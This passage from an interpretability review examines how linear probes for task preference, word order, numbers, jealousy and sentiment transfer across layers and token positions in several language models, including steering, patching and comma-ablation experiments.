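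The matrix also covers only one kind of information, the model's prediction of the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that the tuned lens is designed to find what a model is likely to predict, not what it is computing. The review also cites evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps of a computation more than the logit lens does. For example, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, tested how well pieces of a long number could be recovered from the vector at the number's last token. In a small Llama model, a probe designed for numbers could recover the preceding piece with 99% accuracy. The tuned lens recovered earlier pieces at most two tokens back, and only about half the time. Low transfer penalties for the tuned lens are therefore weak evidence about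 how well probes for other concepts transfer.

### Task preferences in Gemma-3-27B

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, report a matrix for one property, how strongly a model tends to choose a task. They gave Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time and recorded which one it completed. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, which is higher the more often the model picks that task over others. The 6,000 tasks included chatbot requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests.

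The researchers trained linear probes to predict a task's utility from the residual stream at the end-of-turn token, the special token that closes the user's message. Because utility is a number rather than a category, they scored each probe by the Pearson correlation r between its predictions and the utilities of held-out tasks. An r of 1 means a perfect linear match, and 0 means no linear relation. Like AUROC, r doesn't change when all scores are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive constant, so a threshold shift cannot explain a low r in this matrix.

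Gilg and colleagues trained probes at 20 layers from layer 2 to layer 59, about every third layer. Native r was already about 0.6 at layer 2. It rose smoothly to a plateau between layers 26 and 35, where it peaked at 0.825, and then declined slowly. The curve shows no single layer where the preference signal appears.

The probes fall into two groups by the cosine similarity of their weight vectors, a division that the native curve does not show. Probes from layers 2 to 17 form one loosely aligned group, and probes from layers 29 to 59 form another. Within the late group, cosines are at least 0.5, and at least 0.8 between neighbouring probes. Early probes are nearly perpendicular to late ones.

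The transfer matrix has a similar structure. From about layer 26 onward, a probe trained at one layer predicts utility at any other layer in that range almost as well as a probe trained there. Transfer between early and late layers is poor in both directions. Gilg and colleagues conclude that preference is a single axis that stays stable across most of the network. However, layers 26 to 59 cover only a little over half of the model's depth, so "most" somewhat overstates the range. A cosine of 0.5 also corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is a large rotation for a single axis.

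The previous section's general rule for separation has a counterpart for r, which explains how the probes can transfer despite that angle. If the native probe is the best linear predictor of utility at the test layer, its errors are uncorrelated with every linear function of the activations there. Any moved probe then satisfies

r(moved) = ρ · r(native)

where ρ is the correlation between the two probes' predictions. The measured values in the late block stay close to the native ones, so ρ must be near 1 even where the cosine is only 0.5. The formula is approximate here because Gilg and colleagues used ridge regression, which keeps weights small at some cost in fit.

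They found the same mismatch between cosine and transfer in another experiment at layer 32. They prompted Gemma-3-27B to adopt six personas, such as a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character, and trained a separate probe for each persona and for the default assistant. The probes' weight vectors had an average cosine of only 0.09 with one another, but the probes predicted one another's utilities with an average r of about 0.44. This average r was roughly constant from layer 25 to layer 53.

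Since the early probes fail at late layers, the signal they detect must either disappear or be obscured by new variation. These probes may mostly detect a task's topic. Mathematics problems and harmful requests contain different words, and the model favours some topics over others, so topic alone partly predicts utility.

Gilg and colleagues found directions of this sort at layer 32. They removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the procedure. Predictions for new tasks on familiar topics barely got worse, while those for unfamiliar topics collapsed after the first removal. The activations therefore contain many directions that predict utility through topic, and one that works more generally. An experimenter could test whether the early probes rely on topic by scoring the transfer matrix on topics left out of training.

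Gilg and colleagues also compare token positions, but mostly by training a new probe at each position rather than moving a probe between them. In Gemma-3-27B, such probes gave native r values within 0.01 of one another at the end-of-turn token, the token that names the assistant's role and the newline before the answer. This doesn't show that a probe from one position works at another. Their cosine matrices don't show it either, because they compare layers within each position.

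In one comparison, they moved the utility probe from the end of the user's turn to the end of the assistant's turn. They gave the model true and false statements, once in a user's request and once as the assistant's answer, and applied the probe at the end of the turn containing the statement. The probe scored true and false statements differently in both cases, with a separation of about 1.9 within-class standard deviations in Gemma-3-27B. The direction therefore still carries information at the end of the assistant's turn. But the label changed from utility to truth, and there is no baseline probe trained at the assistant's turn, so the result can't be compared with a cell of the layer matrix.

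The persona experiments are evidence that the probe picks up more than the content of the task. The default assistant's probe predicted the evil persona's utilities with an r of 0.24, even though the two sets of utilities had a correlation of −0.15. When Gilg and colleagues placed harmful and harmless answers in the assistant's turn, the probe scored harmless answers higher under the default assistant and harmful answers higher under the evil persona. A probe trained on the output of a separate text-embedding model scored harmless answers higher in both cases. But after the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be sadistic, probes from the original and fine-tuned versions barely worked on each other's activations, with r between −0.10 and 0.05.

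### Where changing the activations changes the choice

A probe can read information that the model no longer uses. To find out where the preference signal affects the model's choices, Gilg and colleagues altered the activations while the model read a pair of tasks.

The researchers began with steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations. They added the probe's direction at every token of one task and subtracted it at every token of the other. At layer 23, an added vector 6% as long as the average activation raised the share of trials in which the model chose the favoured task to about 99%. Reversing the sign lowered it to about 1%, and random directions of the same size had no effect. When they repeated the test across the model, using each layer's own probe, the effect was concentrated between layers 17 and 26 and was largely gone above layer 35.

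The researchers trained these probes at the end-of-turn token but steered at the task tokens, so the direction influenced the choice at positions where they had not fitted it. A direction can influence the choice at a position without being the best one for reading the information there.

Gilg and colleagues next used activation patching. They showed the model the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the activation at the end-of-turn token from that run into the original run. If the copied vector held the choice, the model should switch tasks. Patching any single layer up to layer 24 had almost no effect. The effect grew between layers 25 and 27, and from layer 28 to layer 34 the model switched in more than half of the trials. At layer 35 the effect was again close to zero.

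| Measurement | Token position | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| A native probe predicts utility | End-of-turn token | 2 to 59 |
| Steering strongly changes the choice | Task tokens | 17 to 26 |
| Probes transfer well to one another | End-of-turn token | About 26 to 59 |
| Patching changes most choices | End-of-turn token | 28 to 34 |

These layers suggest that the model evaluates the tasks at their own tokens, attention carries the result to the end-of-turn token, and later tokens copy it from there by about layer 34. After that, the information stays in the residual stream at the end-of-turn token, where a probe can still read it, but changing it no longer affects the answer. Much of the wide transfer block lies in these later layers.

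Patching is less specific than steering because it replaces the whole vector. In a follow-up experiment, copying the activation switched about 84% of choices when only the order of the tasks differed. It still switched about 31% when both tasks in the second prompt were new, so the vector partly encoded the chosen task's position rather than its identity. The patching window therefore shows when the model uses the end-of-turn token, but not whether the probe's direction causes the effect.

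Other results are evidence against treating that direction as the place where the model stores its preference. Removing it from every token at a given layer left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged, even at layer 23, where steering worked best. Removing a random direction changed more choices, between 4% and 25%. This is surprising, because a random direction should have little to do with any particular computation. It may overlap with a few coordinates that have very large values, to which a trained probe would tend to give little weight.

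The probe predicted utility even better in Qwen-3.5-122B (r = 0.946) than in Gemma-3-27B. But steering with it changed the probability of choosing a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma-3-27B. The Qwen test was a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks and six layers, but making the steering up to 40 times stronger did not increase the effect.

### Word order in Greek

*Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) reports moved probes that do worse than chance, whereas those in the preference matrix at worst predict poorly. The study used Llama-Krikri-8B, a Greek and English model with 32 layers, and sentences whose word order can change without changing the meaning. In Greek, the subject of a relative clause can come before the verb, as in "whom the woman saw", which is the canonical order, or after it, as in "whom saw the woman".

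The main experiment used 128 sentences generated from templates, in pairs that differed only in word order. For each sentence and layer, Zacharopoulos and colleagues took the activations at all tokens after the word που, which opens the relative clause, and reduced them to four statistics: the mean, the variance, the skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and the kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). A logistic regression probe then predicted the word order from these four numbers rather than from residual-stream vectors.

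Native AUROC was above chance from early layers, peaked in the middle layers and fell towards chance near the output. Probes on activations from before the end of που performed at chance at every layer, as expected, because the two versions of a sentence are identical up to that point. In the transfer matrix, probes trained at any layer from about 5 to 19 scored above chance on a wide range of other layers. Probes from later layers transferred less well.

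The researchers then trained one probe on the combined data from layers 20 to 31 and tested it at each earlier layer. Its AUROC was significantly below 0.5 across a continuous range of early layers, where it labelled 99.3% of the non-canonical sentences as canonical. Zacharopoulos and colleagues conclude that late layers recode word order toward the canonical form.

The 99.3% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the probe also labelled 98.0% of the canonical sentences as canonical. It gave nearly every sentence the same label, as a threshold shift would. Zacharopoulos and colleagues argue that a loss of information alone would give chance performance without such a strong bias towards one label. However, a loss of information combined with a shift of the mean would produce both chance performance and the bias.

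The difference between the two percentages is also too small to support an argument for inversion. With 64 sentences of each order, it amounts to less than one sentence per layer. A probe that ranked the sentences correctly but had the same shift could have labelled 99.3% of the canonical sentences and 98.0% of the non-canonical ones as canonical, for an accuracy of 50.7% instead of the reported 49.3%.

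The shift probably comes from scaling. Before training, the researchers rescaled each statistic by its median and interquartile range. If they had done this separately at each test layer, the scores would have been centred near the cutoff and the labels roughly balanced. Instead, the labels were nearly uniform, which suggests that the researchers applied the late layers' medians and ranges to the early layers, where activations tend to be smaller.

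The AUROC below 0.5 is much better evidence of inversion, because shifting all the scores equally doesn't change it. The probes' weights also suggest inversion. Zacharopoulos and colleagues subtracted the share of negative weights from the share of positive ones at each layer, and the difference crossed zero around layer 22. Statistics that predicted non-canonical order in earlier layers predicted canonical order in later ones. The signs of individual weights can be unstable when a probe's inputs are correlated or when it performs near chance, as the late probes do. However, the same reversal appeared in two related models and in a larger set of 1,024 sentences, so noise in one small sample probably doesn't explain it.

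The relation between word order and the four statistics reversed, but this can happen without any rotation in the residual stream. Suppose a single entry at one token carries the word order, and all other entries are close to zero. At a middle layer, the entry is 4 for verb-first sentences and 2 for subject-first ones. At a late layer, the values are −2 and −4. A linear probe on the raw vector would rank the sentences correctly at both layers, because the entry is always 2 higher for verb-first sentences. But variance depends on squared values, so it is larger for verb-first sentences at the middle layer (16 against 4) and smaller at the late layer (4 against 16). A probe that used variance would therefore reverse its ranking, even though the direction that encodes word order stayed the same.

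With an inverted ranking, the late probe tends to score verb-first sentences as more canonical and subject-first sentences as less canonical, so the inversion doesn't favour either word order overall. The apparent movement towards the canonical form comes from the threshold shift, and a shift in the other direction would have made nearly every sentence look non-canonical. Zacharopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that establishing recoding conclusively would require intervening on the late layers, and that subject-first order and canonical status always coincide in their sentences. A simpler next step would be a transfer matrix for the raw vectors at a fixed token, which would show whether the direction itself reverses.

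### Numbers, jealousy and a survey of rotation

Number probes in Llama 3.2 1B transfer across nearly the whole model. Štefánik and colleagues trained probes to identify integers from 0 to 999 from the activation at the number's own token. Their probe calculates

scores = Sᵀ(W·h)

where W is a learned matrix and S contains sine waves, each with a learned frequency, height and starting point. The result is a list of 1,000 scores, one for each integer, and the probe picks the highest. Each score is a linear function of h, but the sine waves force the weights for different integers to follow a regular pattern. The probe can therefore identify integers that were missing from its training data, and the researchers tested it on 100 of these.

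Štefánik and colleagues found that probes trained at one layer worked well at neighbouring and distant layers, except when the first or last layer was involved. They also trained probes on all layers but one and tested them on the remaining layer. In six models from three families, these probes were close to 100% accurate at all intermediate layers. Single-layer probes transferred less well in some of the other models, and worst in OLMo 2 1B.

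The probe transfers this widely partly because a number's identity is available at its own token from the beginning, so the model doesn't have to gather it from elsewhere. Štefánik and colleagues tested the separate components inside each layer and found that the outputs of attention largely broke the wave pattern, while the following component partly restored it. They conclude that the residual stream is mainly responsible for keeping the code consistent. The probe's lack of a bias term may also help. Without one, multiplying a vector by a positive factor doesn't change which integer gets the highest score, so growth in vector length causes no errors.

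The break at the first layer shows that the model doesn't carry the number's embedding forward unchanged. The probes spread their weights over many wave features at the input and output, but used only a few in the middle layers of most models. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that using many features at the input and output helps the model distinguish tokens, while the middle layers can use a more compact code.

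Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, studied a more abstract concept, jealousy, using stories about people who fail while someone else succeeds. They built directions for two of its causes, the other person's superiority and the importance of the activity to the narrator. In two Gemma 3 models, some probes from very early layers were highly accurate at their own layers but did poorly at later ones. Shou and Guan suspect that these probes relied on surface features such as sentence length. They give no transfer scores, but the result resembles the early block in the preference matrix, where probes could also have used a cue that later layers no longer keep in the same form.

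A wider survey suggests that large rotations are common while a model is forming a concept. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares a concept's direction at the beginning and end of the range of layers where it takes shape. Across 493 combinations of concept and model, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.285, and it was below 0.5 in 91.5% of cases. A low cosine does not necessarily mean equally poor transfer, since the probes in the preference matrix transferred better than their cosines would suggest.

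### Comparing the matrices

The four matrices differ in both shape and method:

| Study | Model | What the probe predicts | Token position | Score | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and colleagues | Pythia 12B | The model's final prediction | All tokens | Rise in cross-entropy | Low penalties near the diagonal, higher from late to early |
| Gilg and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | Utility of a task | End-of-turn token | Pearson r | Block from about layer 26 to 59, separate from early layers |
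| Zacharopoulos and colleagues | Llama-Krikri-8B | Word order | All tokens after που, combined | AUROC | Block at about layers 5 to 19, below chance from late to early |
| Štefánik and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | Value of a number | The number's own token | Accuracy | Nearly a full square, except the first and last layers |

Some of the differences come from the metrics used. A shift in the mean can raise cross-entropy but doesn't affect Pearson r or AUROC. If the researchers had swapped metrics, the tuned lens might have looked more stable and the preference probes less stable.

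The tasks also differ in when the information reaches the token. A number's value is present from the start, and its block begins just after the embedding. The end-of-turn token starts with no information about the user's tasks, so the model has to bring it in through attention, and the stable block begins much later. The model's prediction of the next token keeps developing until the last layer, which may be why the tuned lens shows a gradual change with distance instead of a block. This explanation is a guess, because there is only one matrix for each kind of information. Probing several concepts at the same token in the same model would test it.

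The matrices give mixed support to the prediction that probes transfer better between late layers than between early ones, with a possible break near the output. The preference probes fit the first part, since late probes agree with each other more closely than early ones do. They were measured only up to layer 59, about 95% of the model's depth, so a break in the final layers could have gone unnoticed. The number probes show a break at the last layer, but they also transfer well between most early layers. The Greek matrix can't test the prediction, because word order is barely readable near the output even with a native probe.

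## Sentiment probes across layers, words and commas

A model has to assemble the sentiment of a sentence from several words, whereas a number's token contains its value from the start. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied this process in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. They looked for a single direction that encodes sentiment at different words, then changed activations along it to test whether the models use it. They found that information about sentiment accumulates at commas, full stops and other neutral tokens before it reaches the end of the text.

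### A direction fitted on adjectives

Tigges and colleagues generated film reviews from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb always express the same sentiment, as in "incredible" and "enjoyed", and the model should continue with a word like "great" or "terrible".

They took the residual-stream vector at the adjective and fitted a direction at each layer in five ways. The first was a logistic regression probe, and the second was the difference between the average positive and average negative vectors. The next two used no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, and K-means splits the vectors into two clusters and takes the line between their centres. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), looks for the direction along which swapping values between a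 positive and a negative prompt most changes the model's output.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while none of the five had a cosine above 0.024 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five approximate the same direction, but the two least similar, found by DAS and K-means, are 43 degrees apart.

They then tested the K-means directions on adjectives left out of the fitting, on the verbs in the template, and on adverbs in a new sentence about a traveller who walks somewhere cheerfully or gloomily. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and layer 0 refers to the embeddings.

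| Layer | Unseen adjectives | Verbs | Adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| 12 | 33% | 58% | 32% |

Each row uses a direction fitted at that layer, so the table shows transfer from one kind of word to another at the same layer, not transfer between layers. The test sets were small. All the adjective and verb scores are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests about a dozen test items, and the adverb scores are consistent with a set of 38.

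The verb scores are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. The adjective comes before the verb and always has the same sentiment, so attention can copy the adjective's sentiment to the verb's token. The direction would detect it there even if the model encoded verbs differently. This copying can't happen at the embeddings, which come before any attention layer, and the direction still classified 83% of the verbs correctly there.

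The adverb sentence contains only one word with sentiment, so it is a stricter test. Probe accuracy on the adverb started at chance and peaked halfway through the model. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, it was still 50% at layer 7, reached 95% at layer 11, fell to 55% by layer 17 and rose to 84% at layer 20.

Sentiment is probably still present at layer 12 of GPT-2 small, despite the collapse there. K-means separates the vectors by their largest difference, which near the output is likely to be the next word rather than sentiment. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025), a probe trained with labels on GPT-2's final layer classified the sentiment of held-out examples with 95% accuracy.

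### Transfer to real film reviews

To test whether the model uses these directions, Tigges and colleagues replaced only the part of an activation that lies along them. If h is the original vector, g is the vector from a prompt with the opposite sentiment and d is the sentiment direction with length 1, the new vector is

h + (g·d − h·d)d

The new vector has g's sentiment score and matches h in every direction perpendicular to d. This is a narrower test than ordinary activation patching.

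They applied it to Pythia-1.4B with 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews with human sentiment labels for each phrase. They used only phrases the model classified correctly, which excluded 17%. The table gives the share of answers that switched between positive and negative, at the best layer for each direction.

| Direction | Template reviews, unseen adjectives | Real reviews |
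|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

A direction fitted on a few dozen adjectives therefore influences how the model judges real reviews, although even the best direction left almost half of the answers unchanged. When Tigges and colleagues used DAS to fit two or three dimensions instead of one, the share of changed answers on real reviews fell to 49.0% and 39.4%, respectively. The extra dimensions apparently fitted peculiarities of the templates.

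The effect on real reviews was usually strongest for directions fitted and applied near the middle of the model. Tigges and colleagues speculate that models form abstract concepts at intermediate layers. Part of the peak may come from the method because, as in the preference experiments, changing earlier tokens has little effect once the final token has copied the relevant information from them. But the adverb accuracies in GPT-2 small and medium, which don't depend on later layers, also peaked near the middle. This supports the idea that the direction is most general there.

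Tigges and colleagues leave open whether they found a universal sentiment direction or the main component of several directions for different tasks. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) gives evidence that sentiment partly overlaps with specific emotions. In models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, a seven-dimensional space built from emotion directions covered 41% to 67% of a sentiment direction trained with labels, far more than random spaces of the same size. Probes using only the emotion features classified 89% to 91% of tweets correctly, and probes on the full activations did better.

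### How negation flips a fixed probe

The directions from layer 1 of GPT-2 small also work as fixed probes at later layers. When Tigges and colleagues applied the K-means direction to text such as "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the words "fail" and "doubt" scored as negative in the first couple of layers and as positive a few layers later.

They collected 27 examples of negation and compared the score at the negated word in layer 1 with its score in layer 10. The score changed sign in every example for logistic regression, in 96% for K-means and DAS, in 89% for the mean difference and in 78% for PCA. They measured the sign relative to the mean activation, so a threshold shift is an unlikely explanation.

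In a transfer test, these flips could look like a failure of the probe. Suppose the experimenter labels every word by its dictionary meaning, so that "doubt" is always negative, and the K-means direction classifies all 27 words correctly at layer 1. At layer 10 it would get 26 of them wrong. If the experimenter labeled the words by their meaning in context instead, the same direction would get all 27 wrong at layer 1 and 26 right at layer 10.

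The scores would also flip if positive and negative sentiment swapped ends of the direction. That swap would affect every sentiment word, including "doubt" in "I doubt it", whereas only negated words should flip if the model has revised the meaning. An experimenter can check this by scoring the same words with and without a negation.

Tigges and colleagues found components in GPT-2 small that appear to make such revisions. They searched for neurons (single units in the part of a layer that follows attention) whose outputs lie close to the sentiment direction. A neuron in layer 3 activates on "hesitate" after a negation, and one in layer 5 activates on negative words after contractions such as "didn't". They traced the layer 3 neuron's input back to layer 1, where an attention head attends from "hesitate" to the preceding word if that word is "not", but doesn't if it is "always". So the model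 detects the negation and then changes the word's score along the existing direction. Tigges and colleagues call these examples anecdotal, but the examples fit a change in the word's score along a fixed direction better than a change in the direction itself.

### The depth at which sentiment becomes readable

Refitted probes can show how much processing a model needs before it represents a negated phrase correctly. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained a probe at each layer of Gemma 3 1B on prompts containing words such as "wonderful", "not wonderful", "terrible" and "not terrible", labelled by their overall sentiment. A probe that simply adds up a contribution from each word can't classify all four. If the words "wonderful", "terrible" and "not" contribute x, y and n, and b is the bias, the probe needs

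x + b > 0 and y + n + b > 0

for the positive phrases, and

x + n + b < 0 and y + b < 0

for the negative ones. Adding the first pair gives x + y + n + 2b > 0, and adding the second pair gives x + y + n + 2b < 0, which is a contradiction.

As expected, accuracy was 50% at the embeddings. It rose to 73% at layer 4, 97% at layer 6 and 100% at layer 8 of 26. Leung averaged the vectors over all the tokens in a prompt, so the curve shows at which layer the composed sentiment becomes readable, but not at which token.

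Leung's probe classified plain positive and negative adjectives with 100% accuracy at the embeddings, even though the test words were absent from the training data. Words such as "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings, so a probe can separate positive from negative words before any layer has processed them. Leung warns that high accuracy at layer 0 is evidence about the input, not about the model's computation. The same warning applies to the founding study, where the K-means direction classified every unseen adjective correctly at the embeddings of GPT-2 small.

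A related problem affects probes moved from isolated words to full texts. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) compares emotional text that contains emotion words with clinical vignettes that convey emotion only through the situation. In all six models tested, probes trained on the vignettes transferred better to the text with emotion words than vice versa. Probes trained on the text with emotion words apparently relied on cues that the vignettes lack. The directions Tigges and colleagues fitted on adjectives may have had the same disadvantage on real reviews.

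Recent work has mostly studied specific emotions rather than positive and negative sentiment. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In smaller models, emotions are often easiest to read in the middle layers, but the exact depth varies. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that, of five depths tested, probes were most accurate halfway through LLaMA 3.2-3B and three quarters of the way through Qwen3-4B. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), accuracy was similar from layer 8 to layer 17, and the layer 11 probe, selected by cross-validation, classified 63.6% of held-out examples correctly.

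Some of this variation comes from the prompt. In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) suspected that differences in prompts and datasets explained why one earlier study had located emotion in early layers and another in intermediate ones. They trained probes for six emotions on the last token of the prompt at each layer, using five models and several datasets. The table shows the probes' accuracies on tweets in Llama-3.1-8B.

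| Prompt | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet with no instruction | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Instruction to identify the emotion | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Longer version of the instruction | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Instruction with examples | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

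Without an instruction, accuracy peaked in the early layers and never exceeded 0.57. With the short instruction, it kept rising until about layer 25. This is probably because the model needs information about the emotion at the last token only when it is about to name the emotion, in which case attention carries that information there from earlier words. The probe at late layers may then detect the answer the model is about to give. The exact wording also matters, since the longer instruction sets the same task but gives almost the same curve as no instruction.

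Shou and Guan's jealousy experiments may show a similar effect. They fitted directions at the last token of a prompt that asked the model to rate, for instance, how large another person's advantage was. In eight models, accuracy fluctuated in the early layers and stabilised near 100% in the middle and late layers. The prompt ended just before the rating, so the late-layer signal could again partly reflect the answer the model was about to give.

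### How attention heads move sentiment to a neutral word

Tigges and colleagues found that at the last token of a template review, GPT-2 small takes the sentiment directly from the adjective and the verb. It also uses the second occurrence of "movie" as a summary token, a neutral token where it gathers information for later use.

They used path patching to identify the attention heads involved. Path patching is a form of activation patching that replaces one component's output only in the input to a chosen later component. They measured the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's scores for positive and negative continuations. The circuit has nine heads, each named by its layer number followed by its head number within that layer.

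1. Heads 7.1 and 7.5, and more weakly 6.4, attend from the second "movie" back to the adjective and the verb. They write sentiment to the token "movie".
2. At the last token, "is", heads 8.5, 9.2 and 9.10 attend to "movie" and read the sentiment stored there.
3. Heads 9.2, 10.1, 10.4 and 11.9 read the adjective and the verb directly from the last token.

The writing heads come before the reading heads, which fits this account. When the researchers patched the whole residual stream at "movie", the patch made a difference at layers 8 and 9, where the main reading heads are. In earlier layers, the writing heads have not finished adding the sentiment, and in later layers, the main reading heads have already copied it.

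In such a short text, the route through "movie" contributes little. When Tigges and colleagues patched the outputs of heads 7.1 and 7.5 where they feed into heads 8.5 and 9.2, the logit difference changed by only 7% and 4%. Patching the circuit along the sentiment direction at the adjective and the verb had a larger effect, reversing 58.3% of the predictions, compared with 97% when they patched all directions.

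Summary tokens play a larger role in a harder task that Tigges and colleagues gave to Pythia-2.8B. In the task, one character hates and avoids parties, another loves and joins them, and both are invited to a gala. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Jack feels very" with "excited" or "nervous", so it has to use Jack's preference rather than the other character's.

The sentiment can pass through two summary tokens before reaching the last token. Heads including 12.2 and 12.17 attend from the second "Jack" and from "feels" to the comma after "Jack loves parties", and copy information from it. Heads in later layers, such as 17.19 and 22.5, then attend from the last token to "Jack" or "feels" and push the prediction towards the right answer. Tigges and colleagues did not fully trace the heads that write to the comma.

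### Patching commas and full stops

Tigges and colleagues measured how much the comma contributes by patching value vectors, the information that attention heads copy from a token. They replaced the vectors from "John hates parties," with those from "John loves parties," and made the reverse swap for the other character. They also held the attention patterns fixed so that attention could not shift from the patched commas to other tokens.

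| Value vectors replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| Phrase only, with the comma's original values kept | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The commas alone therefore contribute about as much as all the words before them, and the two partial effects add up to the full effect. If the commas had been a backup copy that the model used only when the words were missing, patching either alone would have had little effect.

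This experiment replaced the whole value vector, so it shows that the comma carries information about the preference, but not whether that information lies along the direction fitted on adjectives.

Full stops became more important as the preference moved further from the end of the text. Tigges and colleagues changed the phrases to full sentences, such as "John loves parties.", and inserted irrelevant text about hats after each one. They measured this by dividing the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases before them.

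| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Ratio of full-stop effect to phrase effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 extra tokens, the full stops mattered 15% more than the phrases. The ratio would rise if the full stops became more influential or if the phrases became less so, and we can't tell which from the ratio alone. Tigges and colleagues suggest that summaries may matter even more in longer contexts, but four distances in one model are little evidence for that.

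In the comma experiment, the corresponding ratio is 37/38, or 0.97, much higher than the 0.29 for full stops without extra text. Distance may explain part of the gap, because in the comma version another clause follows each preference ("and avoids them whenever possible"). Models also store other kinds of information at full stops, and researchers often train truth probes there.

### Removing sentiment from the commas of real reviews

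To test natural text, Tigges and colleagues again used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They selected reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then removed the DAS sentiment direction from the activations, either at every token or only at the commas.

The paper gives the resulting losses in two ways. Its main text reports drops of 38 and 18 percentage points, while its abstract reports losses of 76% and 36%. The abstract counts only accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing:

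share lost = (100 − accuracy) / (100 − 50)

Removing the direction everywhere reduced accuracy to 62%, a loss of 38/50 = 76% of above-chance accuracy. Removing it only at commas reduced accuracy to 82%, a loss of 18/50 = 36%.

| What the researchers removed | Accuracy afterwards | Share of above-chance accuracy lost | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction at every token | 62% | 76% | −71% |
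| Sentiment direction at commas | 82% | 36% | −18% |
| All variation between inputs at commas | 81% | 38% | −17% |
| Random directions at every token | Over 99% | Under 2% | Less than 1% |

Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the sentiment direction's contribution to accuracy passes through commas, since 18 is 47% of 38. By logit difference, the share is only 25% (18 divided by 71). Accuracy changes only when predicted labels change, so a modest loss of signal can lower accuracy a lot if many reviews are close to the boundary. It is fairer to summarize the share as a quarter to a half.

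For the third row of the table, Tigges and colleagues replaced each comma's entire vector with the average comma vector, which removes everything in it that distinguishes one review from another. This did about as much damage as removing the sentiment direction alone, so most of what the model takes from the commas for this task seems to lie along directions fitted on adjectives.

Suppose that sentiment at the comma lies along its own direction, at an angle θ to the adjective direction, and that later heads read the comma along its own direction. Removing the adjective direction once would leave them a fraction

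1 − cos²θ

of the signal. With a cosine of 0.5, they would keep 75%, and the ablation would do much less damage than replacing the whole vector. The similar losses suggest a cosine closer to 1. This estimate is too simple, however, because Tigges and colleagues removed a direction at every layer. If the directions differ from layer to layer, repeated removal can erase a signal that no single one of them captures. DAS may also find directions that change the output without being the model's usual way of encoding sentiment, a risk that Tigges and colleagues acknowledge.

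These experiments show that the models use sentiment stored at commas, but they do not measure how accurately a probe trained at an adjective would read that sentiment. Measuring this would require training probes at the adjective, the verb, the comma, the full stop and the last token, and testing each at all five positions. Repeating the test at every layer would show at which layer sentiment appears at the comma and whether it is encoded there as it was at the adjective. As with transfer between layers, comparing each moved probe with the one trained at that position would show whether low accuracy comes from a different encoding or a weak signal.

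### Punctuation in other models and tasks

Later studies have tested whether punctuation carries other kinds of information. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) found that the vectors at punctuation marks and words such as "the" contain a surprising amount of information about the context. Removing such tokens from the input lowered scores on tests of general knowledge and long-text comprehension, even when the tokens were irrelevant to the answer. This supports the idea of summary tokens, but less directly than patching does, because deleting commas and articles also makes the text unusual and harder to parse.

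Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They first trained each model on the task. Then, at one layer at a time, they set to zero either the activations at full stops and question marks or all the other activations. They called the punctuation necessary at a layer if accuracy collapsed without it, and sufficient if accuracy held up with only the punctuation left. It was both necessary and sufficient at five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

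The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence of summarising than it appears. It comes from the last five layers, where the question mark alone gave the same pattern. In the example puzzle, the question mark is also the last token, where the model would normally produce its answer. Late in the model, the last token would be necessary and sufficient whichever token it was.

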